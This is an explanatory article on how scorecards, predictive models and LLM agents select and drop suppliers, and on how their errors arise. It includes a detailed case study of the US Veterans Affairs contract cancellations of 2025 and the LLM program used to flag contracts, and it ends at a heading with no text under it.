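# AI systems that select and drop suppliers: how they fail and how errors are contained

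## How software scores, selects and drops suppliers

Procurement means buying what an organisation needs, such as raw materials, cleaning or legal advice, from outside firms. Companies and governments have used computers for this for decades, first to store orders and invoices and later to rank suppliers. Some now also use AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to take actions, such as placing an order, as well as to give answers. An LLM is a model trained on text that can read and write language and follow instructions in plain words.

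Any of these systems can misjudge a supplier. The supplier then loses sales, and the buyer may lose far more if the supplier was critical. A supplier is critical if losing it would stop or badly harm the buyer's operations before a replacement could be ready, regardless of how much the buyer spends with it. There is no public record of an AI agent halting a buyer's operations by dropping a critical supplier on its own. Evidence about such mistakes comes from simulations, experiments, and decisions that software only partly made.

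### One purchase, from request to order

Suppose a factory needs 500 hydraulic seals. An engineer enters a request, and software checks it against the budget and the purchasing rules before routing it to a buyer. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Romano, 2026), an overview from the market research firm IBISWorld, says AI agents already do this kind of checking and routing.

Next, the software searches the factory's purchase history, supplier directories and the web for firms that make such seals. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists a corporate agent that combines a company's spending data with outside market intelligence to recommend qualified suppliers. The system then screens out firms that miss a fixed requirement, such as a safety certificate or a minimum credit rating. It never scores these firms, so one wrong entry in one field is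 enough to exclude a supplier.

The remaining firms send bids, some with freight in the price and some without, and software converts them to a common basis. According to the same catalogue, its bid analysis agent does more than 80% of that work. Then a person or a program awards the contract, registers the winner's bank and tax details and issues a purchase order. *From AI Assistance to Agentic Orchestration with Applied AI* (2026), a presentation by the consultancy BCG, divides the whole process into eight steps, from defining the need to processing the invoice. In this scheme, AI mainly supports people in the early steps and automates the work in the late ones.

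Monitoring begins once the seals are on order. Software compares deliveries with due dates, logs defects and checks for signs of financial trouble. If it finds problems, it can block new orders, cut the supplier's share of the volume or remove the firm from the list of approved sources. Even without these steps, a supplier can lose all its business if the software ranks another firm first for every order, though nobody decided to drop it.

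### Where the data come from

| Data | How an entry comes about | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery records | Software compares the due date on the order with the date on which the buyer's staff book the goods in | The buyer's own delay counts as the supplier's |
| Defect records | Inspectors and users report faulty goods | Damage in storage goes down as a manufacturing fault |
| Invoices | Software matches each invoice with an order and a receipt, then sorts spending by supplier and category | One supplier appears under several names |
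| Credit scores | Agencies combine filed accounts, payment habits and insolvency notices | A notice is out of date or belongs to another firm |
| News | Software searches articles for a supplier's name near words such as "strike" or "recall" | The article concerns a namesake |
| Market prices | Analysts or software collect quotes, price indices and past orders | The price leaves out the cost of switching |

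Even the simplest of these entries depends on someone's choices. The US Department of Defense publishes the choices behind its Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), which scores firms that hold defence contracts. NSLC Portsmouth, a US Navy logistics office, explains the arithmetic in its *SPRS Evaluation Criteria Manual* (2024). A report of the most serious kind of product deficiency counts −2.0, and a report of a shipment discrepancy counts −1.0. A delivery with no quality record counts +0.1 after 90 days. The lack of a record therefore helps the supplier's score slightly, though it may only mean that nobody inspected the goods. For prices, the system compares a bid with an expected range computed from what the government has paid for the item since January 2010.

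Suppliers also affect the data. *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience* (2023), which describes a model that predicts when products will be ready, notes that many suppliers leave the promised delivery time blank to avoid penalties. As a result, only suppliers that commit to a date can miss one.

Records are worst for small purchases. Tail spend is the many small purchases that together make up a minor share of a buyer's spending, and Romano lists the usual defects in its data: duplicate supplier records, inconsistent product descriptions and missing category codes. If an important supplier's name is spelled three ways, software may treat it as three minor suppliers.

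News and financial data have made monitoring continuous. TechTarget's *7 benefits and use cases of AI in procurement* describes a move from annual risk reviews to constant tracking of news, company reports and economic indicators, and BCG advertises a "risk radar" that assigns each supplier a probability of interruption. Constant tracking catches trouble sooner, but it also gives false reports many more chances to set off an alarm.

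### The weighted scorecard

Buyers rank suppliers with a scorecard, which is a weighted sum of measures such as price, punctuality and quality. Each measure might run from 0 to 100, with a higher price score meaning a cheaper offer.

| Measure | Weight | A | B | A after delays at the buyer's dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.4 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| Punctuality | 0.3 | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| Quality | 0.2 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
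| Financial health | 0.1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Total** | | **84.5** | **83** | **78.5** |

Supplier A's total is 0.4 × 75 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 84.5, and A wins narrowly. Suppose A's lorries arrive on the due date but wait two days for a free bay at the buyer's dock. A clerk scans the goods only after unloading, so the system records A as late. A's punctuality score falls by 20 points, although A has done nothing differently. At a weight of 0.3, that takes 6 points off the total. A's new total of 78.5 is below B's, and also below 80, the cut-off under which the buyer's software stops ordering.

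A much smaller fall in A's punctuality score would also have put B first. A led by 1.5 points, so any fall of more than five points reverses the ranking. The weights matter as much as the data. If a tenth of the total weight moves from punctuality to price, B wins by 83.5 to 82.5, even when every record is correct.

SPRS works on the same principle with more moving parts. Leaving aside the age of the records, its delivery score is

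0.6 × (percentage of deliveries on time) + 0.4 × (100 − average days late),

where the second bracket cannot fall below zero. A supplier with ten punctual deliveries scores 100. Log two of the ten as ten days late and the score drops to 87.2. Log the same two as a single day late and it still drops to 87.9, so a short wait at a dock costs a supplier nearly as much as a real failure. A delivery that is past its due date and not yet booked in counts as negative as well. Records lose weight steadily and vanish after three years, which means that a false entry keeps two-thirds of its force a year later.

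The system keeps negative quality records out of the score for 14 days so that the supplier can challenge them. The manual's rules for delivery records include no such delay.

SPRS also adds up ten factors into an overall risk score and gives each supplier a colour based on its rank among all suppliers. The top 5% are blue, the middle 70% green and the bottom 5% red. A firm near a boundary can therefore change colour even if its score stays the same. SPRS's *Supplier Risk* page explains that two reports within the system can also differ, because one leaves out whether a firm is on the defence department's list of qualified manufacturers.

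In the documented uses, officials treat these scores as information. A decision by the GAO, the US congressional audit office that hears complaints about federal contracts, quotes the Defense Logistics Agency's September 2025 assessment of three bidders. They scored 341.20, 319.88 and 226.0 against an average of 278.76, all three were rated green, and the agency found all three acceptable. An automatic cut-off at the average would have removed the third. Under official guidance in *PGI 204.76*, officials likewise respond to a high-risk item with extra conditions, such as approval of a first sample, before resorting to exclusion. Automated scoring is not new, and another GAO decision describes an earlier "automated best value model" that turned vendors' past performance into numbers for comparison.

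### Models that predict failure

A person sets the weights in a scorecard, but in a predictive model a training program works them out from past orders. Each order becomes a row of facts known when it was placed (the supplier, item, price and promised date) together with its outcome, such as the number of days late. The program adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then estimate the outcome of a new order.

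According to *What if?* (2024), Brintrup and colleagues developed one of the earliest such models of supplier delay in 2020, using a manufacturer's planning data to predict late orders. Later models cover aerospace, shipping, online retail and pharmaceuticals. *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (2026) describes a model for shipyards that learns from an event log of each activity in the purchase of pipe sections. It beat the alternatives on every measure the study used.

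The main objection to these models is that their predictions don't show what would happen if the buyer intervened. *What if?* draws this distinction and proposes adding methods of causal inference to estimate the effects of intervening. For example, a model trained on the dock records would correctly predict that Supplier A's next delivery will be booked in late. But that prediction doesn't show whether dropping A would help, because if B took over the same deliveries, its lorries would queue at the same dock.

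### LLM agents that read and act

Scorecards and predictive models need their inputs in tables. An LLM agent can also work from e-mails, contracts and news, and it can act on what it finds. In a typical design, the LLM receives an instruction and a list of tools, such as a search of the delivery database or a command that places an order. It writes a request to one tool, other software carries out the request and returns the result, and the LLM chooses the next step. This repeats until the task is done.

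In an example from the business software company SAP, a supplier e-mails to ask for payment. An AI agent checks whether the goods arrived, whether the invoice is payable and whether payment has already gone out, then offers a member of staff a choice of actions. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to dropping a supplier. Its system can detect from shipment history that a supplier's lead time, the wait between order and delivery, has grown over several months. It alerts the planner, who can then ask for a new plan. The LLM translates between people and machines, while a conventional mathematical model does the optimising.

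*Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, gives the LLM more to decide. Its ordering agent compares alternative suppliers on quality history, reliability and price, and drafts the purchase orders.

These agents inherit the errors of the older tools. An agent that looks up A's punctuality retrieves 75 and may then write a persuasive paragraph about A's decline. LLMs also make their own errors, such as statements that no record supports. Romano cites nine complaints about US federal contracts in 2025 that contained non-existent citations or decisions. The LLM text in those complaints came from the bidders' side, but a buyer's agent can just as easily invent a defect history.

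### Confused names, stale records and incomplete prices

Taylor & Sons Limited, a steel fabricator in South Wales, lost its largest customer in March 2009 after a clerk recorded another company's liquidation against its name. People made every decision without AI, but the false record spread through the kind of data feed that supplier monitoring depends on.

On 28 January 2009 a court ordered the winding-up of Taylor and Son Limited, a firm in Manchester. The order reached Companies House, the UK company registry, without a company number. According to the High Court judgment in *Sebry v Companies House* (Edis, 2015), written policy required staff to reject such documents, but the examiner regarded it as training material and, like his colleagues, searched for the company by name. He handled about 200 documents that day, roughly one every two minutes, and mistakenly selected an unrelated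 firm, Taylor and Sons Limited.

Taylor & Sons' accountant noticed the false liquidation entry three days later, and the registry removed it from its own website that afternoon. But the registry also sold daily data feeds to customers including the credit agencies Experian and Equifax, and the correction did not reach them automatically. One feed received it on 10 March. Two others had no way to change an entry and showed the liquidation until the company became insolvent. By then its suppliers were demanding immediate payment, and its largest customer, the steelmaker Corus, had told it to leave the site. Taylor & Sons went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 9 April. Its owner sued for £8.8 million, according to BBC News' *Companies House mistake 'caused firm's collapse'*.

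It is not certain that the error lost the firm its customer, Corus. Corus gave no evidence, and it wrote that it had no documents about the meeting at which it dismissed the firm. The judge, Edis, concluded on the balance of probability that Corus acted on rumours about the firm's future. The firm had been short of cash before the error, and Edis made no finding on how long it would otherwise have lasted. But he was firm that the error triggered its collapse, and he found no other trigger.

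A system should match firms by a unique number, because firms can have similar names and names change. *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience* uses a fixed supplier code for this reason. If a buyer's system holds an old copy of a record, correcting the source does little unless the system checks the source again before it acts.

An accurate market price can still be misleading because it leaves out the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose supplier A charges $10.00 for a part and market data show the same part at $9.40. On 50,000 parts a year, switching appears to save $30,000 annually. But before a new supplier can deliver, the buyer may have to test samples, audit the plant and renew a safety approval. If this qualification costs $80,000, the switch takes more than two and a half years to pay for itself.

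Requirements can be missing in the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem in an experiment with synthetic purchase records. An agent must choose among four suppliers by lowest landed cost (quantity times unit price, plus shipping). The supplier must also meet a maximum lead time of 6, 10 or 14 days, which the agent does not see at the outset. An agent that never asks may pick the cheapest supplier even when that supplier cannot deliver in time.

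### Mistaken drops and missed failures

Any decision to keep or drop a supplier can go wrong in two ways. A mistaken drop means ending or suspending purchases from a supplier that would have performed well, as with A after the dock delays. A missed failure means keeping a supplier that then fails to deliver. A stricter cut-off reduces missed failures but produces more mistaken drops, so the best cut-off depends on how much each error costs the buyer.

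A buyer notices when it has kept a failing supplier, because the parts do not arrive, but it rarely finds out that a supplier it dropped would have done well, because there are no further deliveries to judge. A model trained on past outcomes is therefore trained only on suppliers that the buyer kept, and this data cannot show that the old cut-off was too strict. The effect on a scorecard is more direct, since a supplier without orders cannot make the punctual deliveries that would restore its score.

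### Recommending, acting after approval, acting alone

The same score of 78.5 can have different consequences, depending on how much the software is allowed to do. In a 2026 study of technology purchasing, the consultancy BCG distinguishes three modes. In the first, software recommends and people decide and act, so Supplier A would appear on a buyer's list of concerns. In the second, the software does the work but a person approves significant decisions, so a person would have to approve dropping Supplier A. In the third, the software decides and acts alone within limits set by the organisation, and Supplier A would receive no further orders.

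The last two can be hard to tell apart. *Flowr* provides for human approval of purchase orders, but its design passes each order to a second agent for transmission at the same time as it shows the order to a person. It is unclear whether approval comes before the order goes out. Approval also does little good if the reviewer sees only the total, because a score of 78.5 gives no reason to check the dock.

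Consultancies and software vendors produced most of the 2026 figures on how common each mode is, and they sell what they are counting. BCG surveyed more than 200 technology buyers and found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. AlixPartners, another consultancy, reports that only about 5% of organisations have fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% are planning or piloting it.

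The software vendor Zycus paid for three further surveys:

- Forrester questioned 261 procurement leaders. By the account in Zycus' *Agentic AI in Procurement* (2026), 48% use agents to analyse spending, 39% in accounts payable and 38% somewhere between purchase and payment.
- The Hackett Group put deployment at 20–30% across purchasing processes, as the trade magazine CPOstrategy (2026) reports. In the same survey 86% were likely to let agents negotiate tail spend autonomously, and fewer than half of procurement chiefs felt confident that they could monitor and control such agents.
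- Foundry asked 240 leaders in January and February. According to Jain (2026), in *Most Procurement AI Investments Are Stalling*, 82% were open to agents that negotiate purchases for them and 6% had them in operation. Foundry's report itself calls its figure for full autonomy an aspirational upper bound.

Many more organisations plan to use AI agents than use them now. The vendor ORO Labs cites research by Ardent Partners in which 67% to 84% of organisations intended to deploy agents within two to three years. CPO Rising's *AI Rising 2026 Pt. 1 (State of Procurement AI Series)* (2026) states that the research covered 311 procurement leaders and that ORO Labs and another vendor, Fairmarkit, sponsored it. In a survey of 101 procurement chiefs, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that individual productivity gains from AI were not yet reaching whole teams.

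These figures conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Many companies use an agent somewhere in purchasing, but few let one make binding commitments. Agents that act alone are best established in tail spend, where Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). None of the figures covers agents that suspend suppliers, so the share of buyers that allow this is unknown.

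### Why a supplier may never learn the reason

A decision is opaque when suppliers, staff or auditors cannot learn who or what made it and on what grounds. Trade secrecy is one cause. A company that sells risk scores may keep its formula secret, and a buyer may hide its cut-off so that suppliers cannot aim just above it. Such secrecy is a choice, since a defence supplier can recompute much of its SPRS score from the published rules.

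Complexity is harder to remove. Supplier A could check a sum of four products by hand, but a predictive model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developers cannot explain. *What if?* reports that researchers see this lack of interpretability as an obstacle to using such models in practice.

Often the problem is simply that nobody wrote anything down. Corus had no documents about the meeting at which it dropped a long-standing supplier. Software could do better because it can store every input and step, but buyers are not convinced that it does. In BCG's survey, 48% named the auditability of decisions as a barrier to using agents, and 53% named accountability for what agents do. TechTarget recommends an audit trail of data, decision points and models, but concedes that it is still difficult to record a system's logic in a form people can review.

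Finally, a supplier can receive the wrong reason for a decision. A letter telling A that it lost the contract over late deliveries would match the scorecard but miss the cause. An LLM agent's explanation can be even further from the real reason, because the LLM generates it like any other text. It may cite quality when the order of the bids or a phrase in a brochure decided the choice. A log of the records the agent retrieved and the commands it issued is better evidence than its explanation, though even a complete log would show A's deliveries as late.

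## The US Veterans Affairs contract review of 2025

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals for veterans, cancelled hundreds of contracts with outside firms. In March an engineer wrote a program that used an LLM to find more contracts to cancel. The program could label contracts but took no action, so it was not an AI agent. People made the final decisions, so the case is evidence about a partly automated process in real use. The engineer published his code, including the LLM's instructions, so several of the program's errors can be traced to their causes.

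The VA used the program to judge whether it needed suppliers' work, not to rate their performance as a scorecard would. A firm that had never missed a deadline could still lose its contract. The VA used "termination for convenience", which lets it end a contract unilaterally, according to Federal News Network's *VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts* (2025).

### The February list

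The cuts began before the program existed. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, wanted the VA to cut 10% of its $67 billion in contracts. According to Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE*, DOGE's staff drew up the first list by picking out more than 870 contracts that looked unnecessary to them, focusing on those classed as "consulting" or "research". The man who led the search had founded a technology start-up and had no experience of managing hospitals. VA staff objected that many of the contracts paid for vital work.

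The VA's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, later found that on 21 February 2025 officials were told to review 1,049 contract actions, obtain approvals and report back to the department's leaders in less than 11 hours, Military Times reports. A contract action is a contract, or a single order or change under one. One person working alone would have had about 38 seconds for each action. Many people shared the work, but deputy under secretaries had to approve the results, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), an article on the commentary site Bureaucracy Times, and a department has few officials of that rank.

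Some offices did not finish the review, but on 25 February VA senior advisers and DOGE representatives told officials to terminate the contracts anyway. At 11:38 that morning Doug Collins, the VA secretary, announced on X that the department was cancelling nearly $2 billion in contracts. Within two hours Steven Lieberman, the acting under secretary for health, e-mailed senior officials to identify more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention, and asked them to reconsider. At 7:17 the next morning a senior contracting official ordered staff to halt every termination in progress.

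Congressional staff heard that week that the VA had cancelled 875 contracts, according to Military Times' *VA claims $2B in savings from contract cuts* (2025). The VA then began to reverse cancellations that might have affected medical care, according to ABC News' *VA begins reversing contract cancellations that support medical care, facilities*. By 5 March, it had reviewed nearly 2,000 professional services contracts and was starting to cancel 585, according to its press release *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). These were worth about $1.8 billion in total, but the VA had already spent half of that.

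The engineer who wrote the AI tool started work on 17 March, so the tool played no part in the February lists, the 11-hour review or the decision to cancel 585 contracts.

The VA reversed some of its terminations of contracts for introducing its new electronic health record system, but many of the affected companies had already laid off staff. Federal News Network obtained documents on at least six companies doing this work, all of them small businesses owned by disabled veterans. On 25 February, the VA also ended a contract for auditing the invoices that contractors submit for medical disability examinations. It reinstated that contract about six months later.

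### How the program read a contract

A presidential order in February 2025 gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, founder of the e-commerce company Gumroad, joined DOGE's team at the VA with no background in health care or government. He thought the VA had 90,000 contracts (the department's figure is 76,000), too many to review manually in that time. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in June 2025 that he finished the first version of his review program on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analysing them.

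ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. The program treated each contract in the same way:

1. It took the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words, and ignored the rest.
2. It sent this text to an older OpenAI model with a request to extract facts such as the contract number and the total value.
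3. It sent the same stretch of text to the model again, now with criteria for deciding whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The model returned a label and a reason.

Lavingia then put the munchable contracts at the top of a list, with the others below, and gave the list to VA employees.

Both requests opened with the same general instructions, which mentioned munchable contracts, "soft services" and diversity programmes. These topics are irrelevant to finding a contract number. In a separate ProPublica analysis of the prompts, experts said that irrelevant instructions can make a model's answers worse.

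The 10,000-character limit puzzled them too, because OpenAI's models can accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had a contract for. The limit mattered because the first pages of a VA contract contain only a sparse summary of the work.

### Where the errors came from

The program valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, which the model overstated almost a thousandfold. ProPublica found that some wrong values came from outdated versions of the contract. In other cases, the document contained several dollar amounts and the model returned the wrong one, or it returned a number unrelated to the contract's value.

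The VA had no need to extract these figures, since public databases such as USASpending already hold them. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the US Treasury, called the method "the lazy approach". Lavingia accepts that it produced errors and says that VA staff later corrected them. Anyone could have spotted the $34 million error without opening a contract. Unrelated contracts don't all cost the same, and 1,100 of them at $34 million each would total more than $37 billion, over half of the VA's $67 billion in contracts.

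Missing text also made the program overlook contracts it was supposed to find. Lavingia had told the model to flag work on diversity, equity and inclusion, but it flagged very few contracts for this reason. Procurement experts pointed out that such details rarely appear in the first few pages.

The mistake over internet service had a different cause, a criterion that was a poor test of what the VA needed. Lavingia told the model to flag anything that did not directly support patient care, along with work that VA staff could do themselves. The model correctly identified what the internet contracts for VA offices were for and applied the criterion as written. It flagged several of them on the grounds that connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that the VA could probably provide it in-house. The first reason is true, but a modern hospital can hardly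 work without an internet connection.

Other terms in the prompt were just as vague. Lavingia did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what made a consultant necessary. He asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable but gave it nothing to compare them with. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one case it wrote that the work was essential for accurate medical records and billing, but still flagged the contract. The people who drew up the February list had made a similar mistake with the invoice audits when they too judged contracts by broad category.

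Whether VA staff could take over contracted work depended on whom the VA employed and could hire, which no contract showed. Lavingia listed tasks that he thought staff could easily take over, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts on that ground. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told ProPublica that this judgement requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, management and staffing. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to shed around 80,000 employees. Lavingia conceded that outside firms might do some of these jobs better.

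The ceiling-lift contract is the clearest case of a decision made on no evidence. Ceiling lifts are hoists that hospital staff use to move patients. The program labelled every extracted field "not found". The model's stated reason for flagging the contract was that there was no evidence of essential medical work, so the services were presumably administrative and the contract met the criteria. The contract actually covered preventive maintenance of the lifts at VA medical centres, and its text described them as critical safety devices for employees and patients.

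Lavingia's rule made this outcome likely. It treated a contract as munchable unless something showed that it supported patient care, so a contract with an empty record would count as munchable. The US defence department's scoring system has the opposite default, counting a delivery without a quality record slightly in the supplier's favour. Both systems use a default in place of missing evidence. But software can easily recognise a record in which every field is empty, and a simple rule could have referred all such contracts to a person.

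A current LLM could read the entire contract and would probably get the values right and find the lifts. It would still have to guess what "necessary" meant and whom the VA could hire.

ProPublica found that whenever Lavingia clarified his instructions in response to a past error, the clarification dealt with contracts that the model had failed to flag. He thought that one group of these clarifications probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the program was not aggressive enough. A person looking for cuts can easily notice that an obvious candidate is missing from the list, but has to know a flagged contract to notice that it keeps patients safe. If corrections come only from people looking for cuts, each one makes the list longer, and nobody counts the contracts dropped by mistake.

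To measure both errors, Lavingia would have needed a sample of contracts that knowledgeable VA staff had sorted into those to keep and those to cancel. He could then have counted the contracts to keep that the program flagged and the contracts to cancel that it missed.

### What the reviewers could do

Lavingia says the VA terminated no contract without human review, and that he would never recommend running his code and simply following the result. In Military.com's *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025), VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz likewise described a "deliberative, multi-level review" involving the career employees responsible for each contract, senior leaders and contracting officials. He told ProPublica that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

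The VA also had a questionnaire for reviewers. According to Bureaucracy Times, it covered whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, required specialised skills that the VA could not hire, or was merely administrative support. Lavingia asked the model much the same questions. A model that has seen only a contract's first few pages often lacks the knowledge needed to answer them, which an employee gains by managing the contract.

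Reviewers had little time or space to explain what they knew. One VA employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service, and an internal e-mail told staff to limit each justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters. The deadline and the length limit both predate Lavingia's analysis, so they show how the VA reviewed lists that people had made. In 255 characters, an employee can explain that ceiling lifts carry patients and need regular inspection, but can hardly add which law requires the inspections, who else could do them and how long a replacement would take to arrange. A buyer needs to know how long replacement would take to tell whether a supplier is critical.

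Some critics doubted that the consultation took place, complaining that the department had ended contracts with little or no input from key staff (Military Times, *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations*, 2025).

The deadline did the most damage when reviewers missed it. In February the order to terminate went out before some offices had finished, so contracts nobody had examined were treated like contracts a reviewer had agreed to cancel. Lavingia's program later treated the ceiling lifts in much the same way. A review with a deadline protects suppliers only if unreviewed contracts continue after the deadline passes.

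More time would not always have helped, because VA staff objected to many items on the first list and the department's leaders cancelled them anyway. But when Lieberman, one of the department's most senior officials, objected by e-mail, the halt followed in less than a day. Publicity may also have played a part. The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Letter to Secretary Collins*, from May 2025, accuses him of reversing the cuts only after the public learned what the contracts were for. The two explanations are compatible, because Collins's announcement and Lieberman's objection came within two hours of each other. Under either explanation, pressure from outside the formal review stopped the terminations.

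All this evidence of haste is about lists that people compiled. It is unclear how long VA employees had to check Lavingia's list, or whether they saw the model's reasons as well as its labels. Both matter because experiments suggest that people can defer too readily to a machine's recommendation.

Many VA employees also could not tell who made the final decision to end a contract. According to Bureaucracy Times, the VA's acquisition office and senior advisers issued at least 47 orders between February and June 2025 to justify, terminate, pause or reinstate contracts. DOGE and the General Services Administration, the agency that manages much federal purchasing, sent further emails. The lists came in different formats, and some included the same item twice. The VA did not set up a database to track the changes until April. An employee who wanted to defend a contract might not know whom to persuade,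 or whether the contract was still on the current list.

Suppliers had even less information. After Lavingia published his code in late March, several VA contractors messaged him, some to protect their contracts and others to ask why they had lost them. Lavingia, a programmer, said he had not made the decision. In EU public tenders, losing bidders have a legal right to reasons.

### The inspector general's report

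In June 2025 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the inspector general to investigate. In their letter, they cited an analysis of more than 650 contracts that the VA had terminated for convenience between 20 January and 30 May (Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, 2025). They also asked about AI's role in choosing those contracts (Government Executive, 2025).

The inspector general responded in September 2026 with *Review of Contracts Terminated for Convenience*, which Targeted News Service lists as report 25-03033-230. Of the 2,210 contract actions the investigators examined, the VA had terminated 435, terminated and later reinstated 100, and never terminated 1,675. Of the 435 that stayed terminated, 375 (86%) were for consulting services, mainly management consulting, administrative and programme management, and strategic communications.

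These figures partly support the department's claim that it cut overhead rather than care, but they also show that it reinstated nearly one in five of the 535 contract actions it had ended. Reinstatements are the closest thing in the record to a count of mistaken drops, although they do not prove that the original decisions were wrong. The true number of mistakes may well be higher, because a contract that the VA wrongly ended and never restored appears in the statistics as an ordinary termination.

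The 435 terminated actions had a combined value of about $1.1 billion over the full life of the contracts, including money that the VA had already paid. The VA describes its savings as more than $1 billion, but the inspector general did not calculate savings. The department had completed termination settlements for 267 of the 435 actions. Of these, 150 cost nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total, an average of roughly $90,000. The remaining 168 had not been settled, so the final cost could be larger.

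The department had meanwhile sent Congress lists that were badly wrong. The table compares two of them with what the inspector general found.

| | List of May 2025 | List of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract actions on the list | 446 | 1,664 |
| Value the VA reported | $120.9 billion | More than $1.4 billion |
| Terminated and not reinstated | 357 | 349 |
| Terminated, later reinstated | 11 | 17 |
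| Never terminated | 78 | 1,298 |

In May, the errors were mostly in the dollar values. The VA valued 16 contract actions at $1 billion or more, although none exceeded $150 million. It reported one at more than $21 billion when its estimated value was just over $74 million. The Senate committee had already pointed out in its letter that the total equalled 28% of the department's budget, and that at least 80 of the contracts had ended under the previous administration.

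These inflated sums resemble the $34 million errors in Lavingia's program, but two officials gave the inspector general explanations that did not involve the LLM. A VA contracting official blamed a dashboard that miscalculated contract values, and the other official blamed employees who did not know federal contracting terminology.

By July the sums looked more plausible, but more than three-quarters of the entries were not terminations. They included 974 supply actions, among them orders for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps, and 151 health care actions such as nursing-home services. Many were orders that had reached their normal end. According to Bureaucracy Times, one official told the investigators that DOGE representatives wanted credit for any contract that ended. Fahrenthold and colleagues found the same practice in the savings DOGE published online. After a hospital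 chaplain died, the VA reported his contract as terminated. It also claimed credit for cancelling three contracts for maintaining patient lifts, though the supplier appeared to have abandoned its warehouse months earlier.

Such records can harm suppliers as well as mislead Congress. DOGE's website still listed at least 35 contracts as cancelled after the VA had revived them, and several vendors listed there had not heard of any change to their contracts. A credit agency or another buyer's monitoring software could treat such an entry as a sign of trouble, as happened with Taylor & Sons.

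The inspector general found that VA contracting officials had generally complied with federal acquisition rules, although the review deadlines were strict (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). The rules on termination for convenience mainly govern how an agency ends a contract and settles what it owes, so an official can follow them and still end a contract that the agency needs.

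The inspector general made no recommendations, and the VA accepted the draft without comment, according to Bureaucracy Times. The VA had already sent Congress a revised list in April 2026, three months after the investigators briefed its officials on their preliminary findings. The inspector general did not check that list.

The public learned little about the AI from the report. Military Times mentions algorithms among the senators' concerns, but its detailed account of the report includes no finding about them. The best evidence on the program is still the code and Lavingia's statements.

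### Did veterans' care suffer?

The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that the cancellations had "no negative impact whatsoever" on care and benefits, and credited a methodical and careful review. In July 2025 Randy Reese of Disabled American Veterans, a charity, said that the VA had so far avoided damaging changes. Blumenthal drew the opposite conclusion from the inspector general's report and accused the VA of recklessly cancelling hundreds of contracts with no thought for the effect on veterans.

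The kinds of contracts that stayed cancelled make serious harm to care less likely, but it is still possible. ProPublica found that the cancelled contracts included maintenance of a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, analysis of blood samples for a VA research project, and tools to measure and improve nursing. The effects of losing such services may take years to show, and would not appear as closed wards or missed appointments.

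Slaven's explanation is less convincing than the claim, because the February review ended with an order to terminate contracts that some offices had not finished examining. If patients were not harmed, much of the credit belongs to Lieberman's objection and the reversals that followed.

### How many cancellations the program caused

Lavingia's program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had cancelled. This overlap does not show that the program caused the cancellations. The VA said at the time that it had ended nearly 600 contracts. If it had chosen 600 at random from its 76,000, about 16 would have been flagged ones. The overlap should be larger than 16 even if the program had no influence, because the department and the program both targeted consulting and support services. Two dozen is a minimum, however,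 because ProPublica had no full list of cancellations.

The dates also suggest that the program did not cause the cancellations. The VA announced 585 cancellations twelve days before Lavingia arrived. The inspector general later counted fewer terminations, 535, including those that were reversed. Fahrenthold and colleagues found that more than 350 of the VA's cancellations came from DOGE's original February list. Kasperowicz said that winding down a contract could take months, so the process may have begun in February for a contract that ended in April or May.

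Lavingia told Fahrenthold and colleagues that he identified more than 4,000 potential new cuts, but that the VA seemed to largely ignore him because DOGE had lost its credibility there before he came. The difference between his figure and ProPublica's 2,000 remains unexplained. He admits the program has flaws, which gives him some reason to play down its effect. But his account fits the change that others saw in the VA, which after February began to treat DOGE's lists as suggestions rather than orders.

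The program may still have changed some decisions. The number of cancelled contracts is uncertain. By June 2025, according to ProPublica, Democrats on the Senate committee had found 655, well above the inspector general's later total. The VA declined to say whether it would keep using the program. To determine whether the program changed the decision on a particular contract, an investigator would need to know who first proposed cancelling it, when, and whether the person who approved the cancellation had seen the model's label.

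## Amazon's automated ordering and the UK grocery code

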